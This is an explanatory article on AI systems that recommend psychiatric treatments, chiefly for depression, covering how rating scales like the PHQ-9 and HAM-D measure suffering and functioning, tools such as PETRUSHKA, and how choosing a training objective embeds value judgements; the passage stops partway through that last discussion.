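# Using AI to recommend psychiatric treatments: safety and ethics when suffering and functioning are hard to measure

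## How psychiatric treatments are chosen, and what an AI recommender does

Psychiatric treatment aims to relieve suffering and to help people function, which means managing work, relationships, self-care and daily life. The treatments include drugs, talking therapies and, for some conditions, electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain. Clinicians choose among them with their patients. To help with this choice, research groups and companies have been building treatment recommenders, which are software that ranks or proposes treatments for an individual patient. Some recommenders apply rules that experts wrote. Others use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, to estimate from the records of earlier patients how a new patient would fare on each treatment.

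Much of this work concerns depression, a common condition with many possible drugs. As elsewhere in psychiatry, it is hard to measure whether treatment is working. A doctor can use a cuff to check whether blood pressure tablets are working, but no instrument directly measures suffering or how well someone gets through a working day. Clinicians, trials and machine-learning systems therefore all rely on indirect measures.

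### Scales, response and remission

The usual substitute is a rating scale, a set of scored questions whose total clinicians treat as a measure of severity. Patients answer the PHQ-9's nine questions themselves, and the total runs from 0 to 27, with higher scores being worse. For the HAM-D (the Hamilton scale, called HRSD or HDRS in some papers) and the MADRS (the Montgomery–Åsberg scale), a clinician or trained rater interviews the patient and assigns the scores.

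A hypothetical 34-year-old teacher has a PHQ-9 score of 16. She sleeps badly, fears gaining weight, and most wants to return to work. Clinicians label her score moderately severe. It is also the lowest score that NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, counts as "more severe" depression. NICE tells clinicians to consider the length of the episode and the disability that comes with it as well as the symptom count. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* (Lam, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) grades an episode by its symptoms or the impairment it causes, whichever is worse, so a teacher with the same score who is too unwell to teach could have a severe episode.

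Response and remission are two ways to define improvement on a depression scale. Response usually means a fall of at least 50% from the starting score. Remission means a score at or below a set cut-off, commonly 7 on the HAM-D, 10 on the MADRS and 4 on the PHQ-9. If the teacher's PHQ-9 score drops from 16 to 8, she has responded, but her score still indicates mild depression and would have to fall another four points for remission.

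### Why the choice is largely trial and error

Antidepressants work better than placebo on average, but it is hard to tell which work better than others. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment* (Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues, 2018) pooled 522 trials with 116,477 patients. All 21 drugs beat placebo, with odds ratios for response (the odds of responding on the drug divided by the odds on placebo) from 1.37 for reboxetine to 2.13 for amitriptyline. If 40 in 100 patients responded on placebo, about 48 would respond on reboxetine and 59 on amitriptyline. Estimates of the differences between drugs were mostly imprecise, though the differences were somewhat larger in trials that compared drugs head to head.

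Guidelines therefore offer a choice of first treatments. *Pharmacological Monotherapy for Depressive Disorders* lists whole classes of drugs, any of which can be used first. *Current progress in targeted pharmacotherapy to treat symptoms of major depressive disorder* reports that, with more than 40 compounds available, clinicians often prescribe from personal experience. NICE tells patients that if a drug is going to have an effect, they should expect it within about four weeks. In *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) note that guidelines generally recommend six to eight weeks on a drug before a change. A wrong first choice can therefore take up most of a school term for the teacher.

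The best-known evidence on how often the first treatment works comes from STAR*D, a large American trial that gave outpatients up to four treatments in succession, all starting with the widely used antidepressant citalopram. Among 2,876 patients, 28% reached remission on the HAM-D and 33% on a self-report scale, according to *Evaluation of outcomes with citalopram for depression using measurement-based care in STAR*D* (2006). In *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the patient-level data, following the trial's original protocol more strictly, and found a remission rate of 25.5%.

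The larger disagreement is over the total remission rate after all four steps, which was 67% according to the trial's investigators and 35% in the reanalysis. The investigators assumed that patients who dropped out would have remitted as often as those who stayed. They also used a questionnaire that the protocol had excluded as an outcome measure because clinic staff were using it to guide treatment. Researchers still dispute the total. Estimates for the first drug are closer, and range from 25.5% in the reanalysis to 37% on the questionnaire, as reported in *Systematic review of structured care pathways in major depressive disorder*.

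Patients who added a drug to citalopram did no better at the second step. _Restoring STAR*D_ (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found remission in 25.0% of those who added bupropion and 25.8% of those who added buspirone. However, new suicidal thoughts appeared in 3.6% of the bupropion group and 13.9% of the buspirone group. Nobody had predicted this difference and it needs replication, but it suggests that drugs with similar remission rates may not be interchangeable.

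Similar average results don't show whether matching treatments to individuals would help. Popescu, Golden and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support*, reason that since treatments are about equally effective across the population, better results must come from matching them to individuals. This assumes that different people respond to different treatments. Suppose two drugs each work for 50 patients in 100. Perfect matching would help all 100 if the drugs work for different people, but it would not improve symptoms any further if they work for the same 50. Matching could still help with side effects, because a patient who dreads weight gain has a reason to prefer one drug even when both would lift her mood equally.

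No existing biological test can settle which treatment to choose. Gene tests come closest to routine use. *Persistent benefit of pharmacogenomic testing on initial remission and response rates* describes how they identify drugs that may need a different dose, carry a higher risk of side effects or have a lower chance of working. The results narrow the options but don't identify the best drug. For patients whose depression has already resisted treatment, *Treatment-Resistant Depression as a Heterogeneous Clinical Syndrome* concludes that the evidence does not justify routinely using biomarkers (measurable biological signs) to choose treatment.

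A recent trial shows how hard it is to match patients to antidepressants. Zhukovsky, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder*, used data from an earlier trial to build an algorithm that labelled patients as likely responders to sertraline, bupropion, both or neither. Its inputs included a brain scan, computer tasks, personality and employment. They then randomly assigned new patients to one of the two drugs. Neither the patients nor the raters knew which drug each patient received. Of the 26 patients whose drug matched their label, 62% responded, compared with 67% of the 21 whose drug did not match.

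A trial of 47 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Zhukovsky and colleagues put more weight on the finding that patients with at least one positive marker improved more than patients with none, whichever drug they took. But only seven patients had no positive marker, and the comparison separates people with a good outlook from people with a poor one without giving a doctor a reason to prefer either drug. To choose between the drugs, the doctor needs a treatment-effect prediction, an estimate of how much better a particular patient would do on one treatment than on the other.

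### From target to decision

A recommender that learns from data connects the purpose of treatment to a prescription through a chain of six parts: target, measure, training objective, prediction, recommendation, and decision. PETRUSHKA, a web tool from the University of Oxford for choosing a first or second antidepressant, includes all six, and Ostinelli and colleagues describe how it works in unusual detail.

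The target is less suffering and better functioning, which for the teacher means sleeping, feeling less wretched and standing in front of a class again. The measures are proxy outcomes, which stand in for that target. PETRUSHKA uses three: the HAM-D score after eight weeks, whether the patient has stopped the drug for any reason, and whether particular side effects occur.

The training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning system is built to predict or maximise. Here the developers fitted separate models to predict each proxy. They used the English primary-care records of 187,757 patients on fluoxetine to estimate how a person with given characteristics does on that drug. They used 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants to compare it with other drugs, because the fluoxetine records could not provide that comparison. The general practices had recorded PHQ-9 scores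 and most of the trials had recorded HAM-D scores, so the developers had to convert one into the other.

The prediction for symptoms is then a sum:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + predicted difference between X and fluoxetine

If the models predicted a HAM-D score of 13 for the teacher after eight weeks on fluoxetine and a difference of −2 for another drug, her predicted score on that drug would be 11. The difference can vary with age, sex, initial severity and individual symptoms such as insomnia, so her poor sleep may change how the drugs rank. The predictions for stopping treatment and for side effects are less personalized. The developers estimated each patient's baseline risk, then applied the same odds ratios between drugs to everyone. The drug most likely to cause weight gain is therefore the same for every patient, and only the size of the risk differs.

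PETRUSHKA turns its predictions into a recommendation by combining the three proxies into one value between 0 and 1. The outcome weights, which set how much each result counts, are a third each for symptoms, staying on the drug and side effects. The patient's answers determine how the side-effect third is divided, so this is where the teacher's fear of weight gain affects the result. The screen shows the three highest-ranking drugs, with dots for the strength of each recommendation and figures for the chosen side effects. Each drug's name appears only after someone selects it.

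The clinician and patient use the tool together during a consultation, and they make the final decision. Using it takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026). Clinicians can exclude unsuitable drugs before the tool ranks the options, and they do not have to follow the ranking.

The calculation does not directly include the teacher's main wish, to return to work. None of the three proxies measures this, and the preference questions concern side effects. NICE advises clinicians to discuss what improvements a person would like to see in their life, so her wish can still affect the choice in the last step, when she and her clinician talk after the software has ranked the drugs.

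### Kinds of recommender

Developers and journalists call systems that do quite different jobs "AI", so a system's inputs and outputs are a better guide to what it does than the label.

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based guideline software | Scale scores and treatments so far | The options a guideline lists for that situation |
| Outcome-prediction model | Patient characteristics, sometimes scans or blood tests | A predicted score or chance of remission for each treatment |
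| System that learns a sequence of decisions | The history of treatments and results to date | The next step, such as continuing, switching or adding a drug |
| General language model | Free text | Free text, which may name a treatment |
| Prescription-renewal system | An existing prescription and the patient's answers to safety questions | A renewal, or a referral to a clinician |

Guideline software doesn't need machine learning. Lam and colleagues sort treatments into lines. A first-line treatment needs good trial evidence and expert agreement that it is safe, tolerable and practical. Second- and third-line treatments are usually reserved for cases where first-line ones have failed or are unavailable. A programmer can turn such a guideline into rules that take a patient's scores at each visit, check for early response or remission, and display the matching advice. Anyone can trace that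 advice back to a rule. But if the guideline lists ten drugs as equally good starting points, the software will list all ten.

Outcome-prediction models are meant to help choose between equally ranked options. Aifred, a Canadian system that Popescu and colleagues studied, combines one with software that follows treatment guidelines. When the guideline rules call for a first-line drug, a neural network (a model that learns patterns from many examples) estimates the probability of remission for several antidepressants. After treatment starts, advice on doses and switching comes only from the rules. Physicians in the study could ignore both the predictions and the guideline advice.

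Other models in this group use biological data. *Towards causal inference-based antidepressant selection with brain and blood biomarkers* combines brain recordings, scans and blood measures to estimate a patient's chance of remission on the treatment received and on the alternative. A patient takes one drug at a time, so nobody can observe how she would have done on the alternative in the same circumstances. That outcome has to be estimated from other people's data.

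A prediction for one drug at one moment also ignores what comes next. STAR*D patients who did not recover on citalopram could change drug or add one, and they had strong preferences about which to do. Only 1.5% agreed to random assignment among all seven options at the second step. Systems that learn a sequence of decisions, often through reinforcement learning, look for a policy, which is a rule for choosing each action, based on everything that has happened so far, to get the best final result. Such a system might start the teacher on a drug with a slightly lower chance of immediate remission because she would have better second options if it failed. Learning a policy reliably takes data on many patients over several steps, preferably with random assignment at more than one of them.

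Developers train general language models, the technology behind chatbots, on vast amounts of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers, usually with no record of which patients recovered on which drug. The teacher could type in her whole story, including her work, and get a fluent reply that takes all of it into account. But a percentage in that reply might not come from a statistical estimate for patients like her.

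Prescription-renewal systems, which Utah has allowed companies to try out, assess whether a patient should stay on a drug that a clinician chose earlier. This is a narrower task than choosing a first treatment, but the system's output can be the decision itself, with no consultation in which the teacher might mention that she has gained weight and is still off work.

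## What rating scales capture of suffering and functioning

A recommender trained on depression scores can learn only about what those scores include. A teacher's PHQ-9 total of 16 enters the system as a single number, but it sums nine answers, none of which is about her job.

### The PHQ-9 item by item

Patients rate how often each of nine problems has bothered them over the past two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3. Here are possible answers for the teacher and for a hypothetical retired man who also scores 16.

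| Problem | Teacher | Retired man |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure in doing things | 2 | 3 |
| Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | 2 | 3 |
| Trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much | 3 | 2 |
| Tiredness or little energy | 3 | 1 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 1 | 0 |
| Feeling bad about oneself, or like a failure | 1 | 3 |
| Trouble concentrating | 3 | 1 |
| Moving or speaking slowly, or being restless | 1 | 0 |
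| Thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

Two people can both score 16 on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and have different problems. One might be a man who thinks about death or self-harm nearly every day, so a clinician would need to ask about his safety at once. The other might be a teacher whose main problems are sleep, energy and concentration. The nine answers can add up to 16 in 23,607 ways. The same answer can also describe opposite symptoms, because the items on sleep, appetite and movement each combine two extremes. A person who lies awake until four can get the same score on the sleep item as one who sleeps until noon.

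The printed form ends with a question about how difficult these problems have made work, home life and getting along with people. That answer doesn't count towards the total, so the teacher's absence from work affects her score only indirectly, through items such as energy and concentration.

Patients also disagree about what the instructions mean. In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) asked people with moderate to severe depression, who had just completed a version of the questionnaire without the item on death and self-harm, to imagine oversleeping nearly every day without minding it. The correct answer to the sleep item is 0 because the oversleeping doesn't bother them, but only 15.5% chose 0, and 75.1% chose the highest score. When asked how they had filled in the real questionnaire, 11.7% said they had gone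 by how often problems bothered them, 47.1% by how often problems occurred, and 41.2% by both. Counting "both" as a mistake is strict because the instructions mention frequency and bother in the same sentence. Total scores did not differ between these groups.

Still, wording can change scores. epocrates' *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Young and colleagues gave the PHQ-9 twice in one telephone call to 200 American adults with depression or anxiety. Before the second round, interviewers told one group to count only symptoms that bothered them. That group's scores fell by 2.6 points on average, while the control group's barely changed. A drop of that size would take the teacher from 16 to about 13, out of the range NICE calls more severe, even if she felt no different. Some participants may have lowered their answers because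 the interviewer seemed to want them to.

In *An intensive longitudinal study on interpretation issues with the PHQ instructions*, Seizer and Schiepek (2026) had 23 depressed patients record every day which symptoms they had and how burdensome these were. Frequency and burden were so closely correlated that using both predicted the weekly PHQ-9 score no better than using either alone. For many patients, it may make little difference whether they rate frequency or burden, though it would for someone who sleeps ten hours and enjoys it.

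### Seven scales, 52 symptoms

Other depression scales contain different questions. In *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017), the psychologist Eiko Fried compared seven common scales, including the HAM-D and the MADRS, and counted 52 distinct symptoms. Of these, 40% appear in only one of the seven scales, according to *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement* (Fried, Flake and Robinaugh, 2022). The CES-D, a questionnaire for surveys of the general population, had the least in common with the others. Its average overlap with them was 31%, where overlap is the number of symptoms two scales share divided by the number that appear in either.

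The scales differ because their developers had different purposes. Max Hamilton designed the HAM-D for inpatients with severe depression and relied heavily on signs a doctor can observe, such as weight loss and slow speech. The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), which patients fill in themselves, concentrates on thoughts central to Aaron Beck's theory of depression, such as pessimism and worthlessness. The MADRS's developers chose items whose scores changed during treatment. It is therefore good at detecting the effects of antidepressants over a few weeks, but it may miss the benefits of a therapy that helps someone handle conflict at home.

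Scales with few symptoms in common can still measure the same thing, just as two history exams with no shared questions can rank students in the same order. *A factor analytic comparison of three commonly used depression scales* (Seemüller, Schennach and colleagues, 2023) compared scores from 755 German inpatients. The HAM-D and MADRS, both rated by clinicians, had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The self-rated BDI correlated only 0.58 with the HAM-D and 0.59 with the MADRS. The same clinician completed both the HAM-D and the MADRS for each patient, which probably raised the correlation between them. But the gap is large, and it suggests that agreement between scales depends more on who does the rating than on which symptoms are listed.

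PETRUSHKA's developers had to deal with that difference when they converted PHQ-9 scores from general practice into HAM-D scores. A conversion can match the two scales for an average patient, but it can't supply answers to questions nobody asked or show what an interviewer would have noticed about the teacher.

### The case against adding up symptoms

Adding up item scores gives a sound measure of severity if the items all reflect one underlying condition and contribute about equally to it. Researchers using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items that vary together, have found from one to seven groups in the HAM-D, BDI and CES-D. Fried and colleagues add that these groupings often fail to replicate, even in different parts of the same sample.

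Symptoms also differ in how much they impair functioning. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* (Fried and Nesse, 2015) describes a study of 3,703 depressed outpatients that related each symptom to how badly patients were functioning. Sad mood accounted for 20.9% of the variation in functioning that the symptoms explained, and sleeping too much for 0.9%. Loss of interest had a large effect on social life, and fatigue had its greatest effect on running a home. Each of these problems can add up to three points to a PHQ-9 score, regardless of how much it impairs functioning.

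A drug's side effects can also change the total score. Fried and Nesse list common side effects of antidepressants that overlap with six of the nine symptoms used to diagnose depression: problems with appetite or weight, sleep, movement, fatigue, concentration and suicidal thoughts. If a drug lowered the teacher's score for low mood from 2 to 0 but made her overeat nearly every day, her appetite score would rise from 1 to 3 and her total would not change. Conversely, the 17-item HAM-D has three items on insomnia, worth up to six points together, so a sedating drug could lower the score through sleep alone. The two-point advantage in the earlier worked example of PETRUSHKA could come entirely from better sleep, which would help the teacher but not a patient who already sleeps too much.

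Fried and colleagues show that depression scores run continuously from healthy to severely ill, with no natural boundary, so researchers choose their own cut-offs. Across 350 trials that used the MADRS, there were 28 different minimum scores for entry, ranging from 5 to 34. A system trained to predict remission learns from a similar cut-off, and patients just on either side of it may feel no different from each other.

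These arguments weaken the case for the total score, but it still has some value. Fried and Nesse accept that depressive symptoms tend to occur together and that a general mood factor usually explains much more of the variation than any other. A high total is a rough sign that someone is doing badly. The critics disagree about what to use instead. Fried and Nesse want researchers to analyse symptoms one by one. Mofsen, Rodebaugh and colleagues (2019), in *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient*, point to six-item versions of the HAM-D and MADRS, which have separated some drugs from placebo better than the full scales. But the short HAM-D leaves out sleep, one of the teacher's worst problems. A short list of symptoms that respond to drugs may be best for testing whether a drug works at all, but a poor guide to which drug she would be glad to have taken.

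### What patients and clinicians want treatment to change

Chevance, Ravaud and colleagues (2020) carried out the largest of these studies, *Identifying outcomes for depression that matter to patients*. They surveyed 1,912 patients, 464 informal carers and 627 health professionals in 52 countries, using four open questions about what people expect from treatment. From 8,183 answers they identified 80 outcomes, 64 of them symptoms and 16 related to functioning. Social isolation was mentioned by 18% of participants and mental pain by 17%. A further 57 outcomes covered matters such as the safety of treatment and stigma.

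Veal, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) then checked how much of that list of 80 outcomes trials were measuring. In *Heterogeneity of outcome measures in depression trials*, they report finding 388 different measures in 450 trials registered between 2018 and 2022. Patients and clinicians compared each item in the most common measures with the list.

| Scale | Symptoms covered, out of 64 | Areas of functioning covered, out of 16 | Share of trials using it |
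|---|---|---|---|
| HAM-D | 42 | 5 | 40% |
| MADRS | 41 | 1 | 31% |
| BDI-II | 28 | 3 | 18% |
| PHQ-9 | 21 | 1 | 14% |

None of the 25 most common measures covered mental pain, a direct name for suffering. The gap may be smaller in practice, because people in mental pain probably also score high on sadness and hopelessness. The judges also counted symptoms generously. For example, they decided that one MADRS item on inner tension covered anxiety, irritability and restlessness, although a single score can't separate the three. Clinicians judged the clinician-rated scales and patients judged the questionnaires, so some of the HAM-D's lead over the PHQ-9 may reflect who judged them. The low counts for functioning are harder to attribute to the judging, because the judges found little coverage of it even with generous counting.

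The 80 outcomes aren't ranked, so they don't show which ones people would put first. Interviews give some idea. For *Patients' and clinicians' perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression* (2020), Kan, Jörg and colleagues held focus groups with 11 patients and interviewed seven clinicians, all from specialist care in the Netherlands. Every clinician named reducing symptoms as an important outcome. The patients talked more about getting out of bed, seeing friends and family, and learning to manage their depression. Nobody with recurrent or chronic depression named being free of symptoms as a goal. Some patients felt that clinicians relied too much on severity scales. The clinicians also wanted patients to resume their social roles, but they didn't regard a return to work, which the teacher wants most, as a necessary goal of treatment.

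Most of those patients had been through several episodes and had adjusted their hopes as a result. A person in a first episode might well expect a full recovery. Kamenov, Cabello and colleagues (2017), in *Research Recommendations for Improving Measurement of Treatment Effectiveness in Depression*, found a similar pattern in another small group. Relationships, work, leisure and daily tasks made up 15–20% of the content of outcome measures in 247 articles, but similar areas made up 37% of what 11 Spanish patients brought up in interviews. How often people mention a subject is only a loose guide to how much they care about it.

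Doctors value functioning too, when asked directly. Demyttenaere, Ansseau and colleagues (2011), in *Do general practitioners and psychiatrists agree about defining cure from depression?*, had 369 Belgian doctors rate 51 items from 1 to 5 for their importance in judging a patient cured. Among psychiatrists, three items on work, social life and family life averaged 4.23, compared with 4.04 for the PHQ-9 items. Among general practitioners, the averages were 4.13 and 3.86. The differences are small, and both groups rated a PHQ-9 symptom, loss of interest or pleasure, highest of all the items. Sales representatives of the drug company Lundbeck recruited the doctors, and 70% of those they contacted did not take part.

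In *Designing Technologies for Value-based Mental Healthcare*, Adler, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians in the United States about what data a health system should collect if it paid for results. The clinicians preferred measures of functioning and engagement to symptom scales. Engagement here means whether patients take their medication or practise the skills they learn in therapy. One clinician described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who, after months of treatment, could now play with his small daughter and was getting on far better with his family. He was still washing his hands a hundred times a day, so a count of symptoms would have shown little improvement.

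The question of payment may have influenced these answers, because it gives clinicians a reason to favour results they can affect directly. Engagement is also a less direct measure of suffering and functioning than symptoms are, since a patient can attend every session and take every tablet without feeling better.

Deterioration is also hard to measure. In *Deterioration in mental health*, Låver, McAleavey and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Norwegian outpatients, who described it mainly as exhaustion from being constantly on guard against the next setback. They also described new or worsening symptoms and hiding their difficulties from other people and from themselves. Someone who hides difficulties could have a steady score while getting worse. Låver and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which patients with poor questionnaire results had become more aware of their problems during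 therapy, so a rising symptom score may sometimes reflect insight. Fifteen interviews can't show how often either happens, but software would misjudge both kinds of patient if it treated every rise as failure and every steady score as stability.

### Measuring functioning

The World Health Organization's Disability Assessment Schedule (WHODAS 2.0), one of several instruments for measuring functioning, covers six areas: understanding and communicating, getting around, self-care, getting along with people, household and work activities, and taking part in community life. People answer either 36 or 12 questions about how much difficulty they have had in these areas over the past 30 days.

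The Sheehan Disability Scale is much shorter. Patients rate from 0 to 10 how much their symptoms have disrupted work or school, social life, and family life or home responsibilities. The teacher might score 10 for work and 4 for each of the others, and anyone reading the three scores would see that work was the most disrupted. A total of 18 out of 30 would lose that information, just as adding up symptom scores does.

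Clinicians can also give one overall rating, such as a Global Assessment of Functioning score from 1 to 100, which reflects symptoms or functioning, whichever is worse. A low score could therefore describe someone with severe symptoms who still goes to work every day. The Social and Occupational Functioning Assessment Scale has the same range but leaves symptoms out, which makes it more useful for finding out whether symptoms and functioning change together.

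A symptom scale is not enough to measure functioning, because the two don't move together closely. In a 2009 review of depression research, the psychologists Patrick McKnight and Todd Kashdan found no more than a moderate correlation between them. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three-quarters of the variation in functioning unexplained by symptoms. They also found that functioning often changed later than symptoms did, which matters for a tool such as PETRUSHKA that predicts symptoms at eight weeks. By then a teacher may be sleeping and concentrating better but not yet back in the classroom, and the data can't show which drug would have got her there.

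Developers who wanted to predict functioning would find little data to train on. Veal and colleagues found that 4% of depression trials used the Sheehan scale and 1% used the WHODAS. More data would help, but functioning has weaknesses as a measure of treatment. Much else affects it. For example, a teacher's return to work may depend partly on whether her school lets her start with a few hours a week. Questions about work also don't apply to a retired man. Some people keep working and looking after their children while feeling wretched, so a system that measured only functioning would overlook them.

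### Where errors come in

Even a scale with the right questions depends on someone's memory and judgement. Patients completing the PHQ-9 have to summarise the past two weeks, and their mood that day can bias what they remember. Mofsen and colleagues note that a depressed person's mood may be very low in the morning and close to normal a few hours later. They compare this with blood pressure, which also varies through the day. In a trial of the heart drug ramipril, 24-hour monitoring showed a fall in blood pressure that clinic readings had missed.

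A patient's standard of comparison can also change. After a terrible winter, the teacher might call an ordinary bad week "fine" and score it lower than she would have a year earlier. Statisticians look for signs of such changes by testing whether a scale's items relate to one another in the same way before and after treatment. Fried and colleagues cite some studies in which depression scales passed this test and many in which they failed. When a scale fails, a fall from 20 points to 10 may partly reflect a change in what the score means. Items can also work differently across groups of patients, which affects the data that models learn from.

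Clinician ratings introduce a different kind of error, because two clinicians may judge the same patient differently. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way. Their agreement on whether the patient had major depression was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In another study, clinicians who followed a structured interview reached 0.62. These figures concern diagnosis, and agreement on severity scores may be better. But Fried and colleagues warn that figures above 0.9 usually come from studies in which both raters watched the same interview. Such studies miss disagreement caused by differences in how clinicians question a patient.

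Patients tend to report more severe symptoms than observers do. For example, a clinician may attribute a mother's broken sleep to her new baby and leave it out of the score, while she counts it. Clinician-rated scales also show larger improvements during treatment than self-rated scales do. Clinicians' optimism could explain part of that difference. Mofsen and colleagues cite an analysis of 96 antidepressant trials in which patients on placebo improved more on clinician-rated scales than on their own ratings. Clinicians may also unconsciously inflate scores at the start of a trial so that patients qualify for it, which leaves more room for apparent improvement later.

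Drug trials mostly use clinician ratings, while trials of psychological treatments mostly use self-ratings. A recommender that ranks drugs and talking therapies together needs to account for this difference. If its developer pooled the ratings without correction, drugs could rank higher because of who rated the patients.

### Daily questions and passive sensing

Phone apps can help avoid some of these errors. In ecological momentary assessment, an app asks patients a few short questions once or several times a day, so they report how they feel now instead of relying on memory. Mofsen and colleagues argue that this would reduce recall errors, remove the rater and show how each symptom changes over time. For the teacher, daily answers might reveal that her mood drops on Sunday evenings before the school week, which a two-week total could not show.

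Mofsen and colleagues argue for the method, but the case for replacing scales with it remains unproven. They acknowledge that frequent questions can become a nuisance and may lower people's mood. People may also skip the questions on their worst days. Memory may be less of a problem than Mofsen and colleagues suppose. In Seizer and Schiepek's study of 23 patients, both the frequency and the burden of symptoms in patients' daily records predicted their weekly PHQ-9 scores. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that the questionnaire captures much of what people felt during the week. Daily questions may be most useful for showing when symptoms occur and what triggers them.

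Passive sensing requires even less of the patient. Phones and wearables record sleep, movement and some social contact in the background, and researchers have used these records to estimate functioning and symptom severity. According to Adler and colleagues, no clinical guidelines exist for using such data in care, and clinicians often get it only from patients who are keen to share it.

These records are hard to interpret. The teacher's phone would show fewer journeys in August whether she was depressed or on holiday, and more calls whether she was seeing friends again or arguing with her bank. No sensor can distinguish a peaceful evening at home from a miserable one. The data are better for tracking parts of functioning, such as regular sleep or leaving the house, than for measuring suffering. Even then, someone has to ask the patient what a change means.

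### Why clinicians and researchers still use scales

Despite their faults, scales are cheap and easy to repeat. The PHQ-9 is free and available in more than 100 languages. Patients can fill it in within minutes at every visit, so clinicians and researchers can compare scores over time and between clinics. Most of the alternatives cost more or have been tested less.

Scales also add structure to judgements that can be very unreliable without it. In the mid-twentieth century, psychiatrists relied on loose descriptions of disorders and unstructured interviews, and two of them agreed on a patient's diagnosis barely more often than by chance. Agreement is higher in today's structured interviews, which suggests that fixed questions help. They probably help at follow-up too. A doctor who sees dozens of patients a week may not remember how badly the teacher was sleeping in March, but she can look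 up the March score in her notes.

In measurement-based care, clinicians routinely collect rating-scale scores and adjust treatment in response. Adler and colleagues cite some evidence that this improves outcomes, although fewer than 20% of mental health clinicians do it. Many of the others find the forms a burden or worry that managers will use the results against them.

Randomised trials make up for some of the errors in rating scales. If patients in both groups misread an instruction or forget their good days equally often, the mistakes largely cancel out when researchers compare the groups. They don't cancel out when the treatments affect the score in different ways, as when one drug causes drowsiness and another causes insomnia. An AI recommender depends on such comparisons between drugs, so it is less protected from these errors than a placebo-controlled trial that looks for a large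 overall effect.

Most critics would keep the scales and add to them. Kurt Kroenke, who led the development of the PHQ-9, said in a comment on the 2026 trial of its wording that clinicians should consider scores alongside functional impairment, the patient's preferences and their own judgement. Veal and colleagues suggest that trials keep using the familiar scales so that results remain comparable, and add others to measure what those scales miss. The HAM-D, the BDI-II and a clinician-rated test of functioning would together cover 59 of the 80 outcomes on Chevance's list. In an ordinary clinic, the three Sheehan questions would be enough to record the teacher's absence from work. Someone would still have to decide how much getting back to work should matter compared with sleeping better or avoiding weight gain.

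## Turning clinical goals into a training objective

Developers have to decide how much work, sleep and weight matter before a recommender can learn anything, because the software needs a single quantity to maximise. Statisticians write such a recommender as an individual treatment rule:

d(x) = argmax over a of E[Y | X = x, A = a]

In this formula, x is what the clinician knows about the patient before treatment, such as age, questionnaire answers and past medications. The letter a is one of the available treatments, and Y is the outcome, with higher values being better. E[Y | X = x, A = a] is the average outcome among patients with features x who take treatment a. "Argmax" means the treatment with the highest average, so d(x) is the treatment the rule recommends for this patient. Comparing these averages is fair only if treatments were assigned at random, or if the records include everything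 that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

Estimating the averages is a factual problem that more data can help solve, but choosing the outcome Y is an ethical problem. Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2012), in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*, point out that the best rule for Y ignores treatment's effects on all other outcomes. Suppose Y is the fall in PHQ-9 score, and two drugs lower the score by 8 and 7 points. The best rule picks the first drug, even if people on the second get back to work a month sooner. Training on more data would only make a learned rule pick the first drug more reliably.

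Choosing to maximise an average is a value judgement too. A drug that lowers scores by 12 points in half of patients and does nothing for the rest has the same average benefit as one that lowers everyone's score by 6. Someone who can't face another failed treatment has a reason to prefer the second drug, but the two rank equally when the objective is the average.

Different outcomes favour the same treatments to some extent, which makes the choice of Y matter less. Turner, Coenen and colleagues (2022), in *Information extraction from free text for aiding transdiagnostic psychiatry*, compared average changes on the HAM-D with average changes on the SF-36, a survey of health and quality of life, in 26 depression studies and found correlations from 0.62 to 0.79. But these are averages for whole groups of patients, and a recommender mostly has to distinguish between drugs whose average effects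 are close. A different Y can easily reverse the ranking of such drugs.

### What each outcome leaves out

Remission is a popular choice for Y because clinicians already use it as a goal and "a 40% chance of remission" is easy to understand. However, a cut-off discards a lot of information. Imagine 100 patients on each of two drugs, all starting with a PHQ-9 score of 16. On the first drug, 30 finish at 4 and 70 at 15. On the second, 25 finish at 4 and 75 at 8. A rule trained on remission would recommend the first drug because its remission rate is 30% rather than 25%. But the average final score is 11.7 on the first drug and 7 on the second, and the 75 patients who halved their scores on the second drug count as failures. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, which tested language models on this yes-or-no outcome, recommends that future models also predict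 the size of the response.

Using the change in score keeps that information, but it counts every point equally. A fall from 27 to 22, which leaves someone severely depressed, counts the same as a fall from 9 to 4, which brings remission. Using the change in score also ignores anything the scale doesn't measure.

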